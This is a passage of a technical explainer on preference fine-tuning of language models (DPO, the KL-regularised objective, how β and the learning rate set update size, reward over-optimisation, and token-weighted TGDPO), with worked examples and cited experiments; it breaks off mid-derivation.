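# Convergence speed and over-optimisation in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

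## What preference fine-tuning optimises, and what convergence and over-optimisation mean

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, in which the model learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. By then the model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It has usually also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the extra stage: comparisons usually cost less to collect than good example answers, and they can lead a model to better responses than the examples contain.

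Anyone who runs preference fine-tuning has to decide how strong to make the training signal. A strong signal changes the model quickly and saves computation, but a model that changes far enough can get worse at its intended task while its score on the training signal continues to rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### From comparisons to rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers call the language model a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a probability distribution over actions. We write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy π gives to response y after prompt x.

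The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To learn from them, most methods assume that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards determines how often a judge picks one response over the other:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The formula above follows exactly if a judge perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum, provided the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The model depends only on reward gaps, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a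 prompt changes no prediction, a fact used below.

The model cannot represent circular preferences, which a group can have even when none of its members does. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people who each rank three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, so no set of rewards fits the group's preferences.

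A *reward model* is a network that estimates r from the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to take the supervised fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the data. This is ordinary binary classification, where the label is which response was preferred.

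### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

Given a reward, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to make the expected reward as large as possible. Practitioners add a restraint, because the reward model is reliable only on responses like those it learned from, and because a policy with no restraint tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The restraint ties the policy to a fixed *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model from which training starts. It measures the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

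KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Because the average is taken over the policy's own responses, the divergence is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference would almost never produce. Most papers call this direction the reverse KL, though Zeng and colleagues call it the forward KL.

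The KL-regularised objective is then to choose the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and the coefficient β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference. The same objective covers training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the only difference lies in where the reward comes from.

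The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the reference probability of each response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale.

The proof is short, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives it in a few lines. Taking the logarithm of the solution shows that r(x, y) equals β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of r in the objective, and for a single prompt the terms collect into

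J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second term is never positive, and by Gibbs' inequality it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, whatever the value of β.

A small example shows how much β matters. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference, and the better one has reward 1 and the other reward 0. In the solution, the better response is exp(1/β) times as likely as the worse one. At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so the better response gets probability 0.73, and the KL divergence from the reference is about 0.11 nats. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the better response gets probability above 0.9999, and the divergence is close to log 2, or 0.69 nats, the maximum when the reference gives both responses equal probability. The reward gap is 1 in both cases, which under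 Bradley–Terry means the worse response would still win 27% of comparisons.

The solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

An equivalent formulation fixes a limit on the divergence, called a *KL budget*, and maximises reward within it. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller β. In the example, a budget of 0.11 nats and β = 1 give the same policy.

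### From the objective to the DPO loss

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 responses of a hundred tokens. For years, practitioners used reinforcement learning to approximate π*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses algebra to avoid computing the sum.

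The derivation starts from the rearranged solution already used in the proof:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

This expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it. Now insert it into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between the rewards of y⁺ and y⁻. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the DPO loss for one pair:

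L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ).

The quantity Δ is the *preference margin*, in the notation of Kruzhilov (2026), *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. It measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does. Training begins with the policy equal to the reference, so Δ starts at 0 and the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, for every β. The quantity β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) is called the *implicit reward* because it replaces the reward model's score. DPO therefore still fits a reward model, but the policy itself serves as that model.

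Kruzhilov points out that β in the DPO loss is the KL coefficient divided by the annotators' noise scale, which the usual derivation sets to 1. A β that suits careful annotators may therefore not suit careless ones.

The other is that DPO and the original objective are not fully equivalent. Every solution of the original problem minimises the DPO loss, but so do other policies, because the loss constrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in each pair, not where the rest of the probability goes. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a case with three responses. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Reinforcement learning on the fitted reward puts all probability on the first response. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second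 response has probability zero, however the policy divides the remainder between the first and the third, even though the data contain no information about the third.

### Online and offline methods

The example depends on where the training responses come from. *Online* methods sample new responses from the current policy throughout training and score them with a reward model. *Offline* methods, of which DPO is the best known, train on a fixed set of preference pairs.

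Three online algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished response will score, and uses these estimates to assign credit to individual tokens. It also clips the update once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio from its value when the response was sampled. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group of responses, but it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping. These algorithms either subtract the KL term from the reward or include it as a separate term in the loss. *Unifying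 ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that the losses PPO and GRPO minimise in practice only approximate the objective J, so the exact solution is their target, but they may not reach it.

DPO is simpler and takes less compute, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. It is hard to test whether it also produces worse responses, because the two families of methods usually differ in many ways at once. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed most of these differences. They used one loss function (IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared error in place of the logistic loss) and changed only the source of the responses. The online version sampled responses from the current policy and ranked them with a preference model trained on the same pairs that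 the offline version used. On four open datasets, the online version generally produced better responses at the same KL divergence, and its best result was higher on all four. The offline policies were better at identifying the preferred response in a pair, which is the classification task used in the loss, but this skill did not carry over to writing good responses.

Online methods do not always have the advantage. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, an online method of the GRPO family solved 32.45% of the problems, slightly fewer than the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning, the largest gain of any method at that size. The paper's explanation is that the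 larger model produces enough correct solutions to learn from its own samples. This is plausible, but tasks with checkable answers suit online training better than tasks scored by a fallible reward model.

### Three things called convergence

Papers on preference fine-tuning often report that one method "converges faster" than another. The phrase can refer to three different events, which need not happen together.

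*Loss convergence* is the point at which the training loss stops falling. It is the easiest kind of convergence to observe and the least informative. With DPO, a pair's loss approaches zero as its margin grows but never reaches it. Training stops in practice because the updates become negligible, which Kruzhilov models as the gradient dropping below a fixed tolerance. The same loss can also correspond to different amounts of change in the model, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A pair reaches a loss of 0.1 at a margin of about 23 when β = 0.1, and about 225 when β = 0.01.

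*Convergence to the regularised optimum* means that the policy approaches π*. Theorems about convergence rates are usually about this. In the rewritten objective above, J falls short of its maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), so the shortfall measures how far the policy is from π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) bases its argument on this equivalence and treats training as gradually approximating a known target distribution. In the two-response example at β = 1, J is 0.50 at the reference and 0.62 at the optimum, so training has to remove a divergence of 0.12. Nobody can compute π* for a real model, so experimenters seldom measure this kind of convergence directly.

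The *quality peak* is the moment at which the model's responses are at their best by some standard outside the training signal, such as human judgement or a strong model's verdict. It is what users care about, and it can come long before the loss settles. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that uses no reference policy. They ran each method once with its default settings and once until the loss converged, and measured how often the responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2:

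| Training | Win rate, default settings | Win rate at loss convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.6% | – |
| DPO | 41.7% | 30.7% |
| SimPO | 39.8% | 4.6% |

By the time its loss converged, DPO had lost its entire gain, and on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, it scored below the starting model (17.9% against 21.4%). SimPO had left the model almost unusable. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset, but it shows that falling loss alone is not enough evidence that a faster method is better.

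Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same separation within a single pass through the data. When β allowed a large KL divergence, quality peaked after about a quarter of the examples and then declined. Across their DPO runs, the loss had little relation to how often the model's summaries won. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn against using even a held-out validation loss to decide when to stop, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's output.

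### Over-optimisation

The gap between the quality peak and the other two events arises because the reward in the objective is an estimate. The field's terms come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The *proxy reward* is the imperfect score that training raises, and the *gold reward* is the trusted measure of quality it stands in for. In real use the gold reward is human judgement, which is expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead and trained proxy reward models on its labels.

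*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training improves the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use essentially this definition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and describe over-optimisation as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. A plateau in quality, or a proxy reward that rises faster than the gold reward, is a milder problem. DPO has no separate proxy score, so over-optimisation in DPO means that the loss keeps improving while the responses get worse.

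Over-optimisation can occur even when training works perfectly. Add a third response to the earlier example, one that the reference produces once in a thousand times. It is as poor as the worse of the other two, with a gold reward of 0, but the reward model has never seen anything like it and wrongly scores it 2. The other responses keep their correct scores of 1 and 0, and the reference splits the remaining probability almost evenly between them. The exact solution then gives these results:

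| Policy | Probability of the overrated response | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 6.66 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

At β = 1 the reward model's error does almost no harm, because the overrated response's low reference probability outweighs its inflated score. As β shrinks, the exponential factor grows, and below about β = 0.16 it makes the overrated response more likely than the good one. The gold reward then collapses while the proxy reward nearly doubles. The policy in every row has fully converged, in the sense that it has reached its regularised optimum, so the collapse comes from the optimum itself.

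Speed and over-optimisation are hard to separate. Lowering β or widening the spread of rewards changes the optimal policy, which depends on the ratio r/β. Raising the learning rate changes only how soon the policy gets near that optimum. But real runs usually end well before they reach any optimum, so a control that changes only speed still affects how far the model has moved from its starting point when training stops. Token-level weights are harder to classify because they change the size of the updates and can also change which policy minimises the loss. For each control, the question is whether a stronger signal only brings the model to the same policy sooner or brings it to a worse one.

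## How β sets the size of a DPO update

In the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), the coefficient β multiplies the preference margin Δ. It scales every update and determines how large the margin must become before the updates fade. With a larger β, the first updates are bigger, but updates fade sooner as the margin grows. Whether a larger β moves the model more or less overall depends on how long training runs and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates.

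### The gradient of the loss

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and the learning rate sets how far a step goes for a given gradient. The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the margin, so its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the margin multiplied by the rate at which the margin changes with the parameters. β appears only in the first of these two rates.

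To find it, write the loss as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)) and differentiate:

dL/dΔ = −β · e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β σ(−βΔ).

The minus sign means that a larger margin lowers the loss, so training raises the margin. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. It equals 1/2 at the start, when Δ = 0, and falls towards zero as training increases Δ.

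The β in front multiplies the whole gradient. The first gradient has size β/2, so halving β halves it. The β inside σ sets how large Δ must get before the loss saturates, meaning its gradient becomes too small to matter. The factor σ(−βΔ) drops to 0.1 when Δ reaches 2.2/β, so with a smaller β the loss saturates at a larger Δ.

At the start of training, the gradient is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.005 for β = 0.01. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 31. At a margin of 100, the gradient is 0.0000045 for β = 0.1 and 0.0027 for β = 0.01, so the smaller β gives a gradient about 600 times larger.

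The β inside σ also changes which policy minimises the loss. Suppose that many annotators judge the same pair and 73% of them prefer the first response. The average loss over their judgements is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.73, which means Δ = 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. The learning rate does not change this target. If the annotators all agree, there is no finite target, and the margin that a run reaches depends on when its updates become negligible.

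### Where training stops

Kruzhilov turns this into a formula by writing τ for the gradient tolerance below which a pair stops moving. The tolerance is a rough summary of several things that end a run: random noise from the choice of training batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives 1 + e^(βΔ) = β/τ, and therefore a final margin of

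Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

The final margin is positive only if β is greater than 2τ. At or below 2τ, the first gradient, β/2, is no larger than the tolerance, so the margin stays at zero. Kruzhilov calls this range the *dead zone*. Just above it, the margin rises steeply with β, because the logarithm grows faster than 1/β shrinks. The derivative is zero when log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1. This holds at v ≈ 3.59, so the margin peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, where it is about 0.28/τ. Beyond the peak, 1/β shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, and the margin declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β.

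The dead zone depends on the learning rate as well as β, because τ depends on the learning rate. Each step changes the margin by the product of the learning rate, the gradient β σ(−βΔ), and a factor for how strongly the margin responds to the parameters. A pair stalls when this change falls below the noise. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves τ, so the peak occurs at half the previous β and the margin reached there doubles.

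### A sweep over β

To test the formula, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset with 36,299 training pairs. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is the learning rate times the batch gradient. The learning rate peaked at 0.0002, each batch held 24 pairs, and each run made six passes through the data. The main comparison covered four values of β with five random seeds each, and a denser sweep covered 14 values with one to five seeds each.

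As expected from the theory, the size of the first gradients was proportional to β, to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. The average size per parameter was 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005, 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.001 and 16.4 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.002.

As the formula predicts, the distance each policy travelled peaked as β varied. The peak fell between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a tolerance of about 0.0006. The table compares the formula's predictions at that tolerance with Kruzhilov's measurements on held-out pairs and prompts.

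| β | First gradient (β/2) | Final margin by the formula | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.001 the first gradient is 0.0005, below the tolerance of 0.0006, so the formula predicts no movement. At 0.002 the ratio β/τ is 3.33, and the margin is log(2.33)/0.002, or 424. At 0.01 the ratio is 16.7, and the margin is log(15.7)/0.01, or 275. The formula correctly predicts that β = 0.002 moves the policy farther than 0.001 or 0.01. These movements are large, because a divergence of 0.83 nats per token adds up to about 83 nats over a 100-token response.

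The formula predicts the size of the movement much less accurately. The policy moved noticeably at β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement, and even at β = 0.0005 it reached a KL divergence of 0.04 per token. At the three middle values of β, the mean margins were about a third of the predicted ones or less. At β = 0.0025, however, one held-out pair in twenty had a margin above 700, well beyond the predicted limit. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the same sweep, so the sweep tests only the predicted shape of the curve.

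The tolerance partly reflects the length of the run. Kruzhilov gives a rough formula for how long a pair takes to reach its final margin. Combined with Kruzhilov's measurements of the margin's response, the formula implies that a run at β = 0.0025 would need four to eight times the 9,078 steps it had. With a longer run, the peak would probably have been at a smaller β.

KL divergence also does not change in proportion to the margin. Between β = 0.002 and β = 0.3, the measured mean margin falls tenfold while the divergence falls about eightyfold. Between β = 0.002 and β = 0.01, the predicted margins happen to differ by the same factor as the measured divergences, about 1.5.

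### Equal losses, different policies

The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so training runs can have nearly the same loss throughout while their policies differ, as Kruzhilov demonstrates. In each comparison below, the run with the smaller β had a larger learning rate, so that the product of β and the learning rate was the same in both runs.

| Dataset and model | β | Final validation loss | Final KL per token (nats) |
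|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.521 / 0.522 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.583 / 0.585 | 0.085 / 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.662 / 0.659 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 0.661 / 0.659 | 4.06 / 1.33 |

The losses converge because the run with the larger β lowers its loss faster at first and then saturates. After half a pass through UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 61,000 training pairs, the run at β = 0.02 had the lower validation loss, 0.566 against 0.573. As that run's gradients shrank, the other run caught up in βΔ, which required twice the margin. It caught up less fully on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset, where the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 during training. The UltraFeedback comparison with Qwen3-4B averages four seeds, while the other three comparisons use one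 seed each.

The two policies trained from Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback also differed greatly in quality. On AlpacaEval 2, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, the policy trained at β = 0.02 won 62.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for response length. The one trained at β = 0.01 won 48.6%. It also scored slightly lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check (78.2% against 79.8%). So the policy that had moved about three times as far wrote worse responses. The loss did not reflect this difference, so it cannot be used to choose β. The comparison covers only the final policies and therefore does not show when quality peaked.

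### The normalised loss

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant so that it starts at zero:

L_norm = (1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 ).

Neither change affects which policy minimises the loss. The gradient becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The coefficient β still determines how soon the gradient fades, but it no longer multiplies the step. If training stops when the gradient's magnitude falls to a fixed tolerance τ below 1/2, the final margin is (1/β) · log(1/τ − 1). This margin is positive for every β and always grows as β shrinks.

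An SGD run with the normalised loss takes the same steps as a standard run if its learning rate is β times the standard one. In the UltraFeedback comparison with Qwen3-4B, the standard learning rates were 0.001 at β = 0.01 and 0.0005 at β = 0.02. Both correspond to a normalised learning rate of 0.00001, so in normalised terms the runs differed only in β. The run with the smaller β drifted further. The difference also shows in the normalised training losses, which ended at −17.5 and −9.0 in a shorter version of the comparison.

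Policies that Kruzhilov trained with the normalised loss at the matching learning rate had almost the same win rates as their standard counterparts, 49.4% and 63.4%. On HelpSteer3, a comparison over eight paired seeds found no significant difference between the two losses. These results confirm the algebra, but they do not show that the normalised loss trains better models than standard DPO with a well-chosen learning rate, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it does.

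As β approaches zero, the normalised loss approaches −Δ/2. The gradient of this limiting loss does not shrink as the margin grows, so nothing in the loss itself stops the margin from growing further. In Kruzhilov's experiments, this limiting loss was less stable than the loss with any positive β tested.

Many methods related to DPO also multiply the gradient by β, including SimPO and KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Token-level methods such as TGDPO add a further multiplier for each token. In IPO, the first gradient is instead proportional to 1/β, so lowering β makes the first updates larger.

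### Why AdamW partly hides the effect

Most of these experiments used SGD, which makes the role of β easy to see. Language-model training more often uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by the learning rate times

m / (√v + ε).

The constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch library, prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by β multiplies both m and √v by β, so the factor cancels as long as √v is much larger than ε. AdamW therefore has much of the same effect as the normalised loss.

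The cancellation fails when β is so small that the gradients become comparable to ε. Kruzhilov uses training logs to estimate the β at which AdamW's first steps shrink to half their full size. The estimate is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on HH-RLHF. Both are far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, which helps explain why the effect attracted little attention. These thresholds fall by a factor of ten or more during training as the gradients grow, so the problem is worst at the start.

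Runs with AdamW at extreme values of β partly agree with this estimate. On UltraFeedback, policies trained with β at or below 10⁻⁶ stayed close to the reference for six passes through the data, while the policy at β = 0.001 clearly learned. But the estimate implies that the first steps at β = 10⁻⁶ should have been about 60% of full size, enough for visible learning. The estimate averages over all parameters, whereas AdamW scales the step for each one separately, so many parameters may have received much smaller steps.

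Optimiser settings can raise the threshold. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used AdamW with ε = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the default. If the gradients were as large as in Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B runs, this ε would halve the first steps at a β of about 0.0007 and shrink them by a tenth at about 0.006. The β of 0.05 that Khorasani and colleagues used would still be above the threshold, but some of the values in Kruzhilov's sweep would fall below it. This comparison is approximate because Khorasani and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters.

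Kruzhilov instead trained with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones (33 million for Qwen3-4B). All four models had between 2.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gradient formula holds for a model of any size, but the position of the peak may differ for larger models or full fine-tuning and would need to be measured again.

### Two readings of β

Published advice interprets β in two ways. The first, which may be called the *KL reading*, is that β measures how tightly training holds the policy to the reference, so a small β permits more drift. This follows from the role of β in the KL-regularised objective. The second, the *step-size reading*, is that β measures how hard training pushes the policy, so a large β causes more drift.

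*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) treats β as the strength of the KL constraint and applies DPO to an agent that retrieves policy documents for medical authorisation requests. Accuracy rose from 79.5% at β = 0.5 to 92.0% at β = 3, which the paper attributes to the stronger tie to the reference model. But training also lasted longer at each higher β, from 500 passes to 2,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of β from that of more updates.

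*SP^2DPO* (2026), which gives each preference pair its own β, takes the opposite view, that larger values bring stronger updates and smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a small β as giving a weak signal and a large one as causing overly aggressive updates. Its results offer only slight support for this, because β = 0.2 worked best on a paraphrase recognition task but the differences were modest.

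*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) is inconsistent about whether a higher β increases or reduces drift. It warns that a high β causes excessive drift, but its controller, which adjusts β during training, raises the baseline β whenever the measured KL divergence exceeds a target. That correction makes sense only if a higher β reduces drift. In Chai's test of fixed values, β = 0.2 beat 0.05 and 0.1, which is consistent with the model learning faster at a larger β in a short run. The test was small, with about 300 pairs, 120 steps, one seed and 50 evaluation prompts.

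*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to reconciling the two. It notes that a very small β lets the policy move far but produces almost no gradient, while a very large β saturates the loss. It recommends starting at 0.1 and searching between 0.05 and 0.5.

The gradient formula shows when each reading holds. The step-size reading is right while most pairs are far from saturation and the optimiser takes steps in proportion to the gradient. This is the case early in an SGD run, throughout an SGD run too short to saturate, and in any run with β below the peak. The KL reading is right once many pairs have saturated, or when the multiplier in front of the gradient is cancelled, either by a learning rate scaled by 1/β or by AdamW at ordinary values of β. With AdamW, changing β between 0.01 and 0.2 barely affects the size of the first updates. It mainly changes how long the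 gradients last, so the KL reading is the better guide in most practical work.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) treats β as "alignment pressure", in line with the step-size reading, and sweeps 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on models with 7 billion parameters. Every run used LoRA, the same learning rate and 200 steps. For Mistral-7B, the reported preference margin rose from 1.4 at the smallest β to 7.3 at β = 0.008, fell to 4.5 at 0.012 and rose again to 8.3 at 0.1, whereas Kruzhilov's formula predicts a single peak.

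Common DPO software logs the margin after multiplying it by β. If Pollanen's reported margins follow that convention, the unscaled margin Δ was 2,800 at β = 0.0005, about 910 at 0.008 and 83 at 0.1. The policies with the smallest β would then have moved farthest, as expected under the KL reading when the optimiser cancels the multiplier. A rise in the logged margin is therefore poor evidence that a larger β pushes the policy farther.

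The sweep also shows that β can affect ability irregularly. Mistral-7B favoured the correct answers on a three-question logic test, on average, only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and near these values the result could change with the random seed. Larger steps were not enough to make LLaMA-2-7B favour the correct answers. Pollanen varied its learning rate by a factor of 20 at three values of β, and the average logic score stayed negative in all nine runs.

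### Choosing β and the learning rate together

Because β and the learning rate interact, tuning them one after the other can miss the best combination. The small-model study on paraphrases first tuned the learning rate at β = 0.2, then tuned β at the best learning rate. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, instead trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters over a grid of combinations.

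With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations of settings differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating computed from pairwise comparisons. A gap of that size means that the better policy wins about 84.5% of the time. The gain from DPO over the supervised fine-tuned model was 176 points, but the worst combinations scored below that model.

Validation loss was a poor guide to the right settings. Mahadik and colleagues scored each choice from 0 (the best combination in the grid) to 1 (the worst). Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss gave an average score of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model that combination was the worst in the grid. The dependence of the loss on β explains only part of this, because even among runs with the same β, the correlation between low loss and overall benchmark performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across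 model sizes.

The learning rate that gave the best chat quality rose between the models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then fell steadily up to 14 billion. The best rate also depended on how success was measured. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but did best on fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following with 2 × 10⁻⁶, five times higher. Both settings used the same β, 0.01.

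Khorasani and colleagues also chose a low learning rate, selecting 1 × 10⁻⁶ for their own variants of DPO after trying 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁶. They trained for only 150 updates of 128 pairs, about half a pass through HelpSteer3. This was enough for standard DPO to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which won 59.4% of comparisons with the original when scored by a reward model. Kruzhilov's SGD runs made six passes through the same dataset, so advice on β from one setting may not suit the other.

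Practitioners can compare settings without finishing every run. Mahadik and colleagues found that checkpoints saved after 20–30% of training gave useful information about the final ranking. But the best settings did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or preference datasets, so each new combination of model and data needs its own trials.

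## Scaling the signal token by token with a reward

The coefficient β is a single number, so it strengthens or weakens the training signal equally for every token in a response. Yet a response may lose a comparison because of a few tokens, such as a wrong date in an otherwise good answer. TGDPO, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, multiplies β by a separate weight for each token. A constant α sets how strongly this weight depends on a token-level reward r̂. Zhu and colleagues report that a larger α makes the loss converge in fewer steps, and that the policy is still good at convergence.

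TGDPO beats DPO in most of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. The evidence that its faster convergence has no drawback is weaker, because losses with different weights are not on the same scale and they did not measure how far their policies had moved from the reference model.

### Deriving a loss with token weights

The log-ratio of policy to reference probability for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Write s for the context at some position (the prompt and the tokens so far), a for the token that comes next, and ℓ for log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ). If the reward of a response is also a sum of token rewards r(s, a), the KL-regularised objective becomes

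J(π) = E[ Σ ( r(s, a) − βℓ ) ],

where the sum runs over the positions in the response.

Zhu and colleagues split this into one problem per position, in which the policy chooses the next token to maximise the average of r(s, a) − βℓ. The split gives an upper bound on the original objective, because the maximum of a sum is never more than the sum of the separate maxima. It also ignores each token's effect on later ones, so an opening token with a low reward of its own gets no credit for leading to a much better answer unless r already includes that effect. A further simplification is to take the contexts from a fixed dataset, since contexts generated by the policy would change during training.

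The next step brings in the token-level reward. Dividing each problem by β does not change its solution, and Zhu and colleagues then replace β with β · f(r̂), where f is any positive function. The policy at each position now maximises the average of

r(s, a) / ( β f(r̂) ) − ℓ.

This has the same form as the original objective, so it has the same kind of exact solution:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp( r(s, a) / (β f(r̂)) ) / Z(s),

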